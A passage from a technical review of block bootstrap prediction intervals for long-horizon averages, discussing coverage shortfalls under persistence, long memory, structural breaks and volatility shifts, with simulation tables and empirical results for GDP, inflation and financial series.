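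Strong persistence causes a further problem at these horizons. Müller and Watson allow for autoregressions whose coefficient is 1 − c/N, so that shocks last for a fixed share of the sample however long it is. With c = 10 and 260 quarters, the coefficient is 0.96. If the latest value is two standard deviations above the mean, the expected average of the next 130 quarters is then above the mean by 0.68 of the standard deviation of 130-quarter averages. This shift does not fade as the sample and horizon grow together, whereas with a fixed coefficient of 0.7 it is only 0.17 and does fade.

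*Long Run Risk in Stationary Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (2022) describes such a series as the sum of a short-run and a long-run component. When the forecast horizon is a fixed share of the sample length, only the current long-run component still matters. Forecasters cannot observe it, so the standard interval uses an estimate. An interval centred on the sample mean ignores the long-run component.

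### How far coverage falls

The size of the shortfall follows from the two variances. The calculation below, which does not come from any of the papers, illustrates this for the 0.7 series. It assumes normal averages and a long horizon.

In the simulations of the block-length rule, the stationary bootstrap's estimate of the long-run variance averaged 7.7 instead of 11.1, which makes the interval 17% too narrow. A nominal 90% interval then extends 1.37 standard deviations either side instead of 1.645, and covers a normal variable 83% of the time.

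Leaving out the error of the mean when m = N/2 makes the interval 1/√1.5 = 0.82 times the right width, which gives coverage of 82%. With both errors the width is 0.83 × 0.82 = 0.68 times the right one, and coverage is 74%. Other horizons give the following figures:

| Horizon as a share of the sample | Coverage with the correct long-run variance | Coverage with 7.7 instead of 11.1 |
|---|---|---|
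| Close to 0 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 74% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |

With 319 quarters, a ten-year horizon is 0.13 of the sample and a fifty-year horizon is 0.63. The variance estimate is the larger of the two problems at ten years, and they are about equally serious when the horizon is half the sample.

The calculation uses the average variance estimate, but the estimate varies from sample to sample, which lowers coverage further. Suppose it is 4.7 in half of the samples and 10.7 in the other half, which still averages 7.7. When m = N/2, coverage is 62% with the low estimate and 81% with the high one. The average is 71.5%, compared with 73.7% if the estimate were always 7.7, because a low estimate reduces coverage by more than a high one increases it.

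A comparison with the simulations of Chudý and colleagues depends on where their intervals are centred. They define the intervals around the sample mean, but their formula for simulated coverage doesn't specify whether it uses the sample mean or the true mean, which was zero. Their figures show that they used the sample mean. In their short-memory design with normal-like shocks, a coefficient of 0.6 and 260 observations, the median kernel-boot interval at a horizon of 130 was 0.91 times as wide as the central 90% range of actual averages. An interval of that width would have 87% coverage if centred on the true mean and 78% if centred on the sample mean, and the simulated coverage was 78.1%. At a horizon of 20, the calculation for the sample mean gives 86%, against a simulated 85.8%.

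The intervals were centred on the sample mean, and the error in that estimate explains most of the gap at the longest horizon. A width ratio of 1 is right only when the mean is known, and the right ratio rises to 1.22 when the mean is estimated and the horizon is half the sample.

The formulas for block length account for the rest. For this series and the best expected length of 9.7, they give a bootstrap variance of about 73% of the true value, which implies a width ratio of 0.86. The simulated ratio before smoothing was 0.84. The 74% in the table is lower than the simulated 78% because the series is more persistent, the sample is shorter and the calculation includes no smoothing.

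### Why long memory breaks the promise

Under short memory, the bias in the long-run variance disappears as the blocks lengthen, but under long memory it gets worse with more data. If the autocovariance at lag k shrinks like 1/√k, the variance of an average over m quarters shrinks like 1/√m. An average over one block of b quarters has a variance proportional to 1/√b, and the resampled horizon contains m/b independently drawn blocks, so the resampled average has a variance proportional to (1/√b) × (b/m) = (√b)/m. The ratio of the resampled variance to the true variance is therefore proportional to √(b/m).

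With blocks of 13 and a horizon of 130, the bootstrap variance is 32% of the true one, and a nominal 90% interval covers about 65% of the time, even if the mean is known. If the sample and the horizon are both ten times as long, the N^(1/3) rule lengthens the blocks only to 28, the bootstrap variance falls to 15% of the true one, and coverage falls to 47%. Coverage continues to fall towards zero as the sample and horizon grow in proportion.

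The bootstrap distribution can also have the wrong shape. Zhang, Ho and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Lahiri in *Block Sampling under Strong Dependence*, which concerns transformations of normal series with long memory, such as their squares. If the dependence is strong enough, the distribution of the average of such a series does not become normal as the sample grows. The distribution of the block-bootstrapped average always does, because it combines many blocks drawn independently. A bootstrap interval for average volatility would then be symmetric even though the true distribution is skewed, and a better variance estimate would not correct this.

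Zhang and colleagues prove that a method that doesn't join blocks still works. It adds up the values in every window of l consecutive observations, with l much smaller than N, and divides each sum by the standard deviation of such sums. The distribution of these scaled sums approaches the right shape, even if that shape is not normal. To apply the method to the mean of the whole sample, the analyst must also estimate how the standard deviation grows with window length, since it no longer grows like √l.

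The quantile method is similar but uses windows as long as the horizon, so it needs no such scaling, which is why Zhou, Xu and Wu's theorem extends to long memory. At long horizons, the forecaster must therefore choose between past averages, which overlap too much, and resampled ones, which lose the long-range dependence. Differencing before resampling, as Chudý and colleagues do for persistent series, limits this loss only if the forecaster chooses roughly the right degree of differencing.

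## What coverage has been measured on simulated and real data?

In the fullest comparison so far, Chudý and colleagues found that nominal 90% intervals from resampled blocks contained between 54% and 87% of long-run averages, depending on the series, when the horizon was half as long as the sample. When the horizon was one thirteenth of the sample, they contained between 81% and 93%. Coverage for the next few periods is usually only a few percentage points below the nominal level, although most of those intervals are built from fitted models or past forecast errors instead of blocks of the series.

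### Long-run averages of simulated series

Chudý and colleagues simulated four kinds of series, two with short memory and two with long memory. In the short-memory series, each value is 0.6 times the previous one plus a shock. In the long-memory series, a shock from j periods ago has weight (j + 1)^(−0.8). One series in each pair has nearly normal shocks, and the other has shocks with tails so heavy that their variance is infinite. For each kind, they ran 10,000 trials with 260 observations and horizons from 20 to 130, so the standard error of a measured coverage rate is at most half a percentage point.

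The table compares the quantile method (percentiles of past averages), kernel-boot (the stationary bootstrap with smoothed percentiles) and the Student-t interval, which uses no resampling. Relative width is the median interval width as a share of the central 90% range of actual outcomes.

| Series | Method | Coverage, horizon 20 | Coverage, horizon 60 | Coverage, horizon 130 | Relative width, horizon 130 |
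|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short memory, light tails | Quantile | 85% | 73% | 48% | 0.47 |
| | Kernel-boot | 86% | 82% | 78% | 0.91 |
| | Student-t | 86% | 82% | 78% | 0.89 |
| Long memory, light tails | Quantile | 81% | 63% | 37% | 0.29 |
| | Kernel-boot | 81% | 68% | 58% | 0.48 |
| | Student-t | 84% | 69% | 58% | 0.48 |
| Short memory, heavy tails | Quantile | 84% | 70% | 44% | 0.36 |
| | Kernel-boot | 85% | 78% | 71% | 0.67 |
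| | Student-t | 84% | 75% | 64% | 0.58 |
| Long memory, heavy tails | Quantile | 81% | 63% | 34% | 0.21 |
| | Kernel-boot | 81% | 68% | 54% | 0.34 |
| | Student-t | 83% | 67% | 52% | 0.32 |

At the longest horizon, kernel-boot raises coverage by 20 to 30 points over the quantile method in all four cases. The paper's text reports a gain of up to 10 points for the last series, but its table shows almost 21.

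Most of the gain in coverage comes from resampling. For the first series at horizon 130, smoothing the percentiles without resampling raises coverage from 48% to 52%, resampling without smoothing raises it to 75%, and doing both raises it to 78%.

Resampling lowers coverage at short horizons. At horizon 20, it reduces the coverage of the unsmoothed method from 85% to 83% for the first series, and smoothing the historical averages without resampling gives the best result (88%). Smoothing with and without resampling have equal coverage at a horizon between 30 and 40 for both short-memory series, and between 40 and 60 for both long-memory series. Scaled to a sample of 319 quarters, these horizons are roughly 9 to 12 years and 12 to 18 years. A forecaster of average growth over the next five years may therefore do better with smoothed past averages than with a block bootstrap.

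Long memory lowers coverage more than heavy tails do. At horizon 130, changing from short to long memory with light tails lowers kernel-boot's coverage by 20 points, while changing from light to heavy tails with short memory lowers it by 7. Heavy tails lower the Student-t interval's coverage more, by 13 points. Under long memory, the Student-t interval covers 84% at horizon 20, compared with 81% for kernel-boot, but this advantage is gone by horizon 130.

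Chudý and colleagues also built 67% intervals. At horizon 130, half the sample length, the kernel-boot intervals covered 54%, 38%, 50% and 36% of outcomes for the four series, in the order of the table. Even in the short-memory cases, they covered only about half of outcomes instead of two-thirds.

### Daily financial data in place of quarterly data

Chudý and colleagues next ran a pseudo-out-of-sample test on three daily series: S&P 500 returns from 1926 to 2014, the squares of those returns (a measure of volatility), and the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1954 to 2015. To imitate a macroeconomic forecaster, they used only 260 days of data for each interval, about as many observations as there are quarters between 1947 and 2014 (272). The horizons again ran from 20 to 130 days. The daily series give about 180 separate 130-day outcomes for stocks and 116 for Treasury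 bills.

Before resampling, they half-differenced the squared returns and fully differenced the bill rate. They compared their intervals with those of Müller and Watson, which allow for several forms of persistence, and with a residual bootstrap. The table shows the most cautious version of Müller and Watson's method, called "robust", and the version of the residual bootstrap that simulates daily paths and averages each one.

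| Series | Method | Coverage, 20 days | Coverage, 60 days | Coverage, 130 days | Relative width, 130 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 returns | Kernel-boot | 90% | 89% | 82% | 0.77 |
| | Student-t | 88% | 86% | 78% | 0.70 |
| | Müller and Watson, robust | 92% | 95% | 96% | 1.43 |
| | Residual bootstrap | 82% | 72% | 63% | 0.57 |
| Squared returns | Kernel-boot | 93% | 90% | 87% | 0.31 |
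| | Student-t | 91% | 92% | 89% | 0.37 |
| | Müller and Watson, robust | 90% | 88% | 86% | 0.26 |
| | Residual bootstrap | 79% | 65% | 52% | 0.10 |
| Treasury bill rate | Kernel-boot | 89% | 85% | 76% | 0.11 |
| | Student-t | 92% | 90% | 82% | 0.13 |
| | Müller and Watson, robust | 90% | 80% | 72% | 0.12 |
| | Residual bootstrap | 42% | 47% | 46% | 0.16 |

For stock returns, kernel-boot did better than the simulations with heavy tails had suggested. Daily returns have little autocorrelation, so little of it is lost where blocks join. Kernel-boot's 82% coverage also matches what an interval should achieve at this horizon if its only fault is ignoring the error in the sample mean. Müller and Watson's robust intervals were nearly twice as wide and covered too much. They contained 96% of the outcomes, and 82% at a nominal 67%.

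The other two comparisons are close. For squared returns at 130 days, kernel-boot and the robust intervals differ by only two outcomes. For Treasury bills, kernel-boot contained 88 of the 116 outcomes, the robust intervals 84 and the Student-t interval 95. With 116 trials, a coverage rate near 76% has a standard error of four percentage points, so this test is too small to rank kernel-boot against the robust intervals on bill rates.

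The widths for squared returns and bill rates are useful only for comparing methods, because they are divided by the spread of outcomes over the whole history. Bill rates ranged from near zero to more than 15%, so an interval for the next six months can be a tenth as wide as that spread and still be wide enough.

For squared returns, good coverage at one level also did not guarantee good coverage at another. At 130 days, kernel-boot's 90% interval covered 87% of outcomes, but its 67% interval covered 78%. The 67% interval was too wide and the 90% interval slightly too narrow, probably because volatility has rare, very large spikes.

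Assuming the wrong kind of persistence reduced coverage more than any other choice. The simplest version of Müller and Watson's method, which assumes short memory, covered 85% of stock outcomes at 130 days but only 25% of bill-rate outcomes. The residual bootstrap did poorly on bill rates at every horizon. An alternative that fits the model to moving averages of the series covered 47% at 130 days. Replacing simulation with a formula raised that to 68%, so the bootstrap did not improve coverage here.

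The residual bootstrap's figures for squared returns are also less reliable than the others. The printed percentages at 130 days are consistent with about 60 trials instead of 180, so the simulation probably failed to produce an interval in many windows.

### Ten-, 25- and 50-year intervals for GDP and inflation

Chudý and colleagues then applied kernel-boot to macroeconomic series. The table gives their intervals for average annual growth in US real GDP per person and US consumer prices. Most rows use quarterly data from 1947 to 2014, and the rest use annual data starting in 1920.

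| Series | Data | Nominal coverage | Next 10 years | Next 25 years | Next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | Quarterly | 67% | −0.88% to 4.65% | −1.11% to 4.76% | −0.87% to 4.68% |
| | Quarterly | 90% | −2.97% to 6.78% | −2.96% to 6.59% | −2.86% to 6.48% |
| | Annual | 90% | −5.00% to 8.44% | −4.30% to 8.47% | −4.92% to 8.24% |
| Consumer prices | Quarterly | 67% | −4.75% to 1.61% | −6.32% to 2.04% | −9.43% to 3.29% |
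| | Quarterly | 90% | −9.00% to 4.03% | −10.54% to 6.57% | −14.95% to 7.46% |
| | Annual | 90% | −6.02% to 12.65% | −9.00% to 12.13% | −8.13% to 12.87% |

These ranges are so wide that they rule out very little. The 50-year interval from quarterly data runs from a fall of about three quarters in GDP per person to a rise of about 25-fold. The annual data give even wider ranges for GDP because growth was more volatile in the early twentieth century.

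Chudý and colleagues report that their GDP intervals are wider than Müller and Watson's and their inflation intervals are about two points lower. They think the extra width may reflect real uncertainty. It also reflects the decision to half-difference GDP growth.

The first of these horizons has passed. The US consumer price index rose from 234.8 in December 2014 to 315.6 in December 2024, about 3.0% a year, which is well above the 67% interval from quarterly data but inside the 90% interval. GDP per person grew by a little under 2% a year, which is inside every interval. One decade is not enough to establish a coverage rate, but the inflation outcome is consistent with the suspicion that differencing made the centre of the interval too low.

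### Why 70 years of data cannot test a 25-year interval

The coverage rates from the daily data do not carry over directly to the macroeconomic intervals. Chudý and colleagues matched the sample size and the ratio of forecast horizon to sample size, but quarterly growth and inflation behave differently from daily returns and bill rates. They tested half-differencing only on squared returns, which are known to be persistent, and did not measure how it affects the coverage of intervals for growth rates.

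The macroeconomic series have too few outcomes to measure the coverage of intervals for 25-year averages. Suppose a forecaster has 68 years of data and uses the first 18 to build the first interval. The remaining 50 years contain only two separate 25-year averages. Intervals with true coverage of 90% would contain both averages with a probability of 81%, and intervals with true coverage of 70% would do so with a probability of 49%, so two hits would barely distinguish between them.

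Starting a new forecast every quarter gives 101 overlapping trials instead of two separate ones. But consecutive outcomes share 99 of their 100 quarters, so one unusual period causes either a long run of misses or none. A forecaster needs about 70 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, that a nominal 90% interval covers only 80%. Each outcome spans 25 years, so this would take more than 1,700 years of data.

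A forecaster might try to account for the overlap by applying a block bootstrap to the record of hits and misses. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* compared ways of estimating the uncertainty of a measured coverage rate, including the moving block bootstrap and a normal approximation with a variance formula that corrects for autocorrelation. Both substantially understated the uncertainty in simulated series with strong memory. Estimating it from the spread of coverage across blocks of the original series, without joining them, did much better. But even with a good estimate of the uncertainty, two outcomes would carry little information.

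### The next few periods: simulated autoregressions

Forecasts for the next few periods are much easier to test, and the relevant methods for them start from the latest observation. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero (2025), in *Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression*, compared several of these methods on autoregressions with samples as small as 25. For each design, they generated 500 series, built an interval from each, and drew 1,000 possible futures from the true model to measure how often the interval contained them. The table shows results for nominal 95% intervals when the series has a coefficient of 0.6 and normal shocks.

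| Method | 25 observations, 1 step ahead | 25 observations, 3 steps ahead | 50 observations, 1 step ahead | 50 observations, 3 steps ahead | Average width, 25 observations, 3 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 91.3% | 89.0% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 4.35 |
| Thombs and Schucany, backward bootstrap | 91.9% | 89.7% | 93.4% | 92.3% | 4.51 |
| Pascual and colleagues, residual bootstrap | 91.9% | 90.1% | 93.5% | 92.5% | 4.57 |
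| Pan and Politis, resampled forecast errors | 93.8% | 92.0% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 5.03 |
| Novo and Sánchez-Sellero, resampled forecast errors | 93.6% | 93.4% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 5.63 |
| True distribution | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 4.78 |

With 25 observations and a forecast three steps ahead, intervals from the textbook formula miss the actual value more than twice as often as they should. Compared with the formula, the residual bootstrap of Pascual and colleagues raises coverage by only about one percentage point, and the method of Pan and Politis raises it by three. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero's best version also resamples forecast errors, but it simulates estimation error by randomly weighting the observations instead of generating new histories. Its coverage is 93.4%, and its intervals are 18% wider than the true ones. With 50 observations, every method's coverage is within three points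 of the target.

When shocks are skewed, an interval can have nearly correct average coverage but miss far more often on one side than the other. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero repeated the test with shocks that have occasional large positive values. One step ahead with 50 observations, the textbook interval covered 94.3% of outcomes, but 5.5% fell above it and 0.2% below, whereas a correct interval would have 2.5% on each side. The residual bootstrap of Pascual and colleagues covered 94.4%, with 3.2% above and 2.4% below. For a forecaster worried about inflation overshooting, this more even split is a larger benefit than the gain in average coverage.

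Coverage also fell as the coefficient approached 1, and more so at longer horizons. One reason is that estimated coefficients are biased downward, which makes distant outcomes look less uncertain than they are. With a true coefficient of 0.95 and 40 observations, the average estimate is about 0.85. A nominal 90% interval based on this estimate for the value eight quarters ahead is 23% too narrow and contains the actual value about 79% of the time, even if its centre is correct.

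Clements and Taylor (2001), in *Bootstrapping prediction intervals for autoregressive models*, used the bootstrap to allow for estimation error and to correct the coefficients for small-sample bias. They also considered correcting the multi-step forecasts, which depend nonlinearly on the coefficients. Kim (2002), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive models of unknown or infinite lag order*, treated the number of lags as unknown and chose it with a standard criterion. He compared textbook and bootstrap intervals under normal and non-normal shocks. The "bootstrap-after-bootstrap", which uses a first round of resampling to correct the coefficients and a second to build the interval, did substantially better than the others. Its advantage was largest in small samples and for series with a unit root or near-unit root.

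### Past forecast errors and misspecified models

The simulations above all fit a model of the right type, but Lee and Scholtes tested what happens when the model is of the wrong type. They simulated series of 120 observations and compared nominal 80% intervals from the textbook formula with intervals based on percentiles of past forecast errors from windows of 30 observations. They averaged the results over 1,000 series and 1,000 possible futures for each.

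| True series and forecasting model | Textbook, 1 step | Textbook, 10 steps | Past errors, 1 step | Past errors, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression (0.85), correct model, normal shocks | 79% | 74% | 78% | 73% |
| Autoregression (0.85), correct model, skewed shocks | 89% | 76% | 78% | 73% |
| Autoregression (0.85), forecast as a random walk | 80% | 92% | 78% | 76% |
| Random walk, forecast as an autoregression | 78% | 67% | 78% | 71% |
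| Autoregression (0.85), forecasts one standard deviation too high | 59% | 69% | 78% | 74% |

Percentiles of past errors have no advantage over the textbook formula when the model is correct and the shocks are normal. But their coverage varies less across the five cases, from 71% to 78%, compared with 59% to 92% for the formula. Their coverage is still several points too low ten steps ahead, and it is worst for the random walk, which is not stationary.

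Lee and Scholtes then used nine monthly real exchange rates against the US dollar, from 1974 to 2010 for five countries and to 1998 for the other four. A real exchange rate adjusts for price levels, and economists have long disagreed about whether such rates have a unit root. Each interval used 120 months of data, and each country supplied 317 or 183 trials. For one month ahead, with an autoregression as the forecasting model, the results at a nominal 80% were as follows:

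- Percentiles of past errors covered between 76% (Canada) and 84% (Japan and France).
- The textbook formula also did well, with coverage between 76% and 83%.
- Percentiles of the last 120 values of the series covered between 38% (Canada) and 68% (the UK).

The third method, the closest to a block bootstrap of the series itself, has coverage as poor as the theory suggests for persistent series. Lee and Scholtes found that the other two methods differed more at longer horizons. For forecasts up to ten months ahead, the percentiles of past errors gave similar coverage with an autoregression and a random walk, while the textbook formula's coverage varied with the model and the country.

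Misses were not always spread evenly over time, even when average coverage was good. Lee and Scholtes applied a test that checks coverage and the clustering of misses together. It did not reject the 80% intervals built from past errors for any of the nine countries, but it rejected the 95% intervals for Canada, where measured coverage was 91%.

### Recent tests on macroeconomic data

Newer tests on macroeconomic series have few outcomes even at short horizons. The 2026 study of revised inflation figures had 134. In 134 independent trials, intervals with 90% true coverage will usually contain between about 85% and 95% of the outcomes.

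Attolico's test period for Singapore's GDP ran from the first quarter of 2017 to the second quarter of 2023 and included the pandemic. Over these 26 quarters, a correct 95% interval would miss once or twice on average. An interval with a true coverage of 90% would still have a one in four chance of missing no more than once.

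## What do structural breaks and regime shifts do to the intervals?

None of the simulated series in these tests had a structural break, but real economies change. The effect on a block bootstrap interval depends on what changed and when. If the mean shifted during the sample, the interval is centred in the wrong place, which does the most harm at long horizons. If the volatility shifted, the centre is about right but the width is wrong. If the economy keeps moving between a few states, coverage can be right on average but wrong within each state. If the break comes after the forecast date, the sample does not reflect it.

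### A past shift in the mean

Suppose the mean of a series rises by d after a share s of the sample, while the noise around the mean stays stationary. The sample mean is then (1 − s)d above the old mean, while the current mean is d above the old mean. An interval centered on the sample mean is therefore too low by s·d.

The shift also widens the interval. Before the break, the mean of the series is (1 − s)d below the sample mean, and after the break it is sd above it. The variance of these deviations over the sample is s(1 − s)d². Two resampled values from the same block nearly always come from the same side of the break, so this amount also enters their covariance. Summed over positive and negative lags, the shares of pairs that lie in the same block come to b for fixed blocks and 2b − 1 for geometric ones. If few blocks straddle the break, the long-run variance of the artificial series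 is therefore about

- g(0) + b × s(1 − s)d² for fixed blocks
- g(0) + (2b − 1) × s(1 − s)d² for geometric blocks,

where g(0) is the long-run variance of the noise, apart from the usual loss at the joins.

In this example, the noise is independent and normal with variance 1, the mean rises by d = 1 halfway through a long sample, and b = 10. The interval is centred 0.5 too low. The long-run variance is 1.25 when single observations are resampled, 3.5 with fixed blocks and 5.75 with geometric blocks. The figure of 5.75 applies only to long horizons. At 20 quarters the effective figure is 3.8, because many geometric blocks run past the end of the horizon. The table gives the half-width of a nominal 90% interval for the average of the next m quarters, with the interval's coverage in brackets. The correct half-width is for an interval centred on the current mean.

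| Horizon m | Right half-width | Single observations | Fixed blocks | Stationary bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.84 (90%) | 1.84 (90%) | 1.84 (90%) |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.41 (35%) | 0.69 (80%) | 0.71 (83%) |
| 40 | 0.26 | 0.29 (9%) | 0.49 (47%) | 0.56 (65%) |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.18 (under 1%) | 0.31 (3%) | 0.38 (11%) |

At 20 quarters, the interval is centred in the wrong place and every miss is on the high side, but the interval is also almost twice as wide as it should be. The extra width keeps coverage at 80%, which resembles the ordinary shortfall of a block bootstrap. At 100 quarters, the width no longer compensates for the error in the centre, because the width shrinks with the horizon while the error stays at 0.5.

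The width shrinks because the mean changes far more often in the artificial series than in the data, where it changed once. Half of the joins connect blocks from opposite sides of the break, so with b = 10 the mean changes every 20 quarters on average. A 100-quarter average of an artificial series therefore covers about five changes, which largely offset each other.

The table uses a normal approximation for the resampled averages. At 20 quarters, many of these averages come entirely from one side of the break, so their distribution is flatter than a normal distribution. Using their actual percentiles instead lowers the stationary bootstrap's coverage from 83% to about 80% and leaves fixed-block coverage unchanged.

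The date of the break matters as much as its size. If it comes nine-tenths of the way through the sample (s = 0.9), the centre is off by 0.9, but s(1 − s) is only 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a mid-sample break, so the blocks add little width. Coverage with fixed blocks at 20 quarters is below 10%. If the break comes a tenth of the way through, the added width is the same but the centre is off by only 0.1, and coverage is about 95%. Recent breaks therefore do more harm to coverage, and they are also the hardest to detect, because few observations follow them.

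The quantile method, which takes percentiles of past averages, works better with this kind of break because it doesn't join blocks. If the horizon is much shorter than the time on either side of the break, nearly every past average comes entirely from one side. With a break at the midpoint, the highest 5% of all past averages are the highest 10% of those from the current mean, so the interval covers 90%, even at 100 quarters. But it extends 0.63 on either side, almost four times the correct half-width. With a break nine-tenths of the way through, the highest 5% of all past averages make up half of those from the current mean, and coverage falls to 50%.

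### Small breaks and long horizons

In the first row of the table, the same break leaves coverage for the next quarter at the nominal 90%, but the misses are lopsided, with 9% of outcomes above the interval and 1% below. The squared error in the centre is 0.25, which is small next to the noise variance of 1 in a single quarter but large next to the variance of 0.01 in a 100-quarter average.

This helps explain why forecasters disagree about how much breaks matter. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?*, a summary of research with Tom Boot, compares forecasts from models that allow for a break with forecasts from models that ignore it. Modelling the break makes a point forecast more accurate only if the break is large, about three standard deviations if it comes early in the sample and more than one even if it comes late. In ten-year windows of 130 US macroeconomic series, a standard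 test for changing parameters found many more breaks than the researchers' own test, which targets only breaks large enough to matter for the forecast.

Those thresholds come from the trade-off in a point forecast between using outdated observations and discarding useful ones, and they do not apply to intervals for long-run averages. The break in the example is one standard deviation at the midpoint. By those thresholds it is too small to be worth modelling, but it reduces the coverage of a 100-quarter interval to about a tenth or less.

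All of these coverage figures are calculated, not simulated. Researchers have simulated bootstraps on series with breaks, but not for prediction intervals. Cho and Kirch (2022), in *Bootstrap confidence intervals for multiple change points based on moving sum procedures*, build intervals for the dates of the breaks. They estimate the dates, resample single observations within each segment, estimate the dates again in every artificial series, and build the intervals from the spread of the new estimates. Their method performs well in simulations with independent errors. It also accounts for the error in an estimated break date, which, counted in observations, does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

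### How much may the mean vary before the bootstrap fails?

Gonçalves and White prove a general form of this widening, in which each observation can have its own mean. The block bootstrap's variance estimate for the sample mean converges to the true variance plus an extra term, which is the variance the bootstrap would give if it resampled the means themselves, without noise. For a single shift, this term is the b × s(1 − s)d² or (2b − 1) × s(1 − s)d² derived above. It is zero if all the means are equal.

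The bootstrap therefore gives the right variance only if this term vanishes. Gonçalves and White require the average squared deviation of the means from their overall average to shrink faster than 1/b as the sample grows. A shift of fixed size never meets this condition, because its average squared deviation stays at s(1 − s)d² while the blocks lengthen. The shift would have to shrink faster than 1/√b. With blocks of 10 and a break at the midpoint, the shift must be below 0.2 standard deviations for a fixed-block bootstrap to add less than 0.1 to a noise variance of 1.

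Even that is not strict enough for prediction, because the theorem concerns the spread of the historical sample mean around the average of the historical means, and a forecaster needs the current mean. A shift of 0.2 in the mean at the midpoint of the sample puts the centre of the interval off by 0.1. For a 20-quarter average, coverage is still 88%. For a 100-quarter average, 0.1 is one standard deviation, and coverage is 76%.

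### Breaks that look like long memory

A shift in the mean also distorts the block length that the rule chooses. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, prove that shifts in the mean add the same positive constant to the sample autocovariance at every lag. With one break, the constant is s(1 − s)d². With several, it is the variance of the period means, weighted by period length. It does not disappear as the sample grows, and in a large sample it is all that remains at long lags. This happens even when the noise is independent, as in the example, and *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (2025) shows that a classical test then finds autocorrelation too often.

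In a finite sample, the autocorrelation caused by the break declines slowly with the lag, because pairs of observations further apart more often straddle the break. For the example with 319 quarters, the expected autocorrelation is about 0.20 at lag 1 and falls in a straight line to zero near lag 106. The Politis and White rule compares these values with a band of ±0.18. They stay outside the band until lag 12, and the rule gives an expected block length of 27 quarters for the stationary bootstrap and 31 for circular blocks. Without the break, the best length would be 1 because the noise is independent.

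In this case the mistake raises coverage, because longer blocks put fewer changes of mean in each artificial series and so widen the interval. With an expected block length of 27 instead of 10, coverage at 100 quarters rises from about 10% to roughly 40%, but the interval is nearly three times as wide as the correct one and still has the wrong centre.

Structural breaks and long memory can both produce a correlogram that starts low and declines very slowly, and economists have found them hard to tell apart. Granger and Hyung (1999), in *Occasional Structural Breaks and Long Memory*, simulated 2,000 observations of independent noise around a mean that shifted, on average, once every 100 observations. The autocorrelations started at about 0.44 and were still declining slowly hundreds of lags later. They also estimated a memory parameter, which is 0 for short memory, 1 for a unit root and in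 between for long memory. The estimate was 0.75, although the series was only noise with occasional shifts in its mean.

Long memory can also be mistaken for structural breaks. Granger and Hyung applied a standard break-detection method to long-memory series that had no breaks. Allowed a maximum of 50 breaks, the method found 12 in a series with an estimated memory parameter of 0.09, 26 in one with 0.50 and 42 in one with 0.81. When they subtracted the estimated means between these false breaks, the memory estimates tended to fall below zero, so the procedure had removed real dependence.

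Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, measured how often a researcher would be misled in samples of ordinary size. They ran 10,000 trials for each design and tested at the 5% level whether the series had short memory. With 300 observations, about the number of quarters of US GDP data, the test rejected short memory in 14% of trials when shifts almost never happened and in 75% when the mean had a 1% chance of shifting in each period.

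A shifting mean of this kind has a unit root in the long run, so rejecting short memory is not itself an error. But a test of the unit root also rejected it in 36% of trials. In another design, which does have short memory, the mean switches between 0 and 1 and has a 99% chance of keeping its current value each period. The short-memory test still rejected short memory in 76% of trials with 300 observations, and in nearly all trials with 4,000.

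Berkes, Horváth and colleagues propose a test to separate the two explanations. Berkes, Horváth and colleagues (2006), in *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean*, start from the usual statistic for a change in the mean, which adds up deviations from the sample mean and looks for the date at which the running total is furthest from zero. They proceed as follows:

1. Split the series at that date.
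2. Compute the same statistic separately for each part, scaled by an estimate of its long-run variance.
3. Take the larger of the two.

If the series has short memory and one break, the split removes the break, and the larger of the two parts' statistics follows a known distribution. If the series has long memory, both parts still have it, and the larger statistic grows without limit as the sample grows. The test extends to more breaks if the analyst can set an upper limit on their number.

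Diebold and Inoue doubt that the distinction between long memory and rare breaks always matters. They argue that long memory can be a convenient way to describe a series with rare breaks, and useful for prediction, and they see dubious value in calling one label true and the other spurious. Berkes and colleagues agree that for short-term forecasts an analyst can fit a simple model to the data after the last estimated break, but they hold that the choice between long memory and breaks matters for long-term forecasts.

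A forecaster who mistakes a break for long memory will probably difference the series before resampling. The simulated paths then start from recent values, which centres the interval closer to the current mean, but the interval is too wide. A forecaster who mistakes long memory for a break will keep only the data after the supposed break, which understates how far the series can wander and makes the interval too narrow. The first mistake is safer if coverage matters more than width.

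### A past shift in volatility

The volatility of several US macroeconomic series fell sharply in the mid-1980s, at the start of what economists call the Great Moderation. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, notes that much of the macroeconomic literature still assumes constant volatility, which causes forecasts of the whole distribution to break down when volatility changes.

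Suppose the mean stays the same, but the standard deviation of independent noise falls from 1 to 0.5 at the midpoint of the sample. The resampled series draw equally from both halves, so their variance is the average of 1 and 0.25, or 0.625, and their standard deviation is 0.79. The interval is 58% wider than it should be, and a nominal 90% interval covers 99% of outcomes. If the standard deviation instead rises from 0.5 to 1, the interval is 21% too narrow and covers 81%.

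Unlike the error from a shift in the mean, this error is the same at every horizon, because the width of the interval and the spread of the outcomes shrink together. It also does less damage, because it does not move the interval's centre. But it can last for decades. US data from 1947 include almost four decades before the Great Moderation, and those years widen every interval that uses the full sample.

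Block bootstraps remain formally valid in the sense of Gonçalves and White when volatility shifts, because their condition restricts only the means. The bootstrap correctly estimates the variance of the sample mean, which depends on average volatility over the whole sample, but a forecaster needs the volatility of the coming years.

Shifts in volatility also look like long memory, but in the size of movements rather than their direction. Mikosch and Stărică found shifts in the variance of a series of asset returns that could explain why the autocorrelations of absolute returns decline slowly. Most recessions in the period stood out as structurally different, and the largest change came between 1973 and 1975, around the oil crisis. A simple GARCH model fit the first ten years well but not the longer series.

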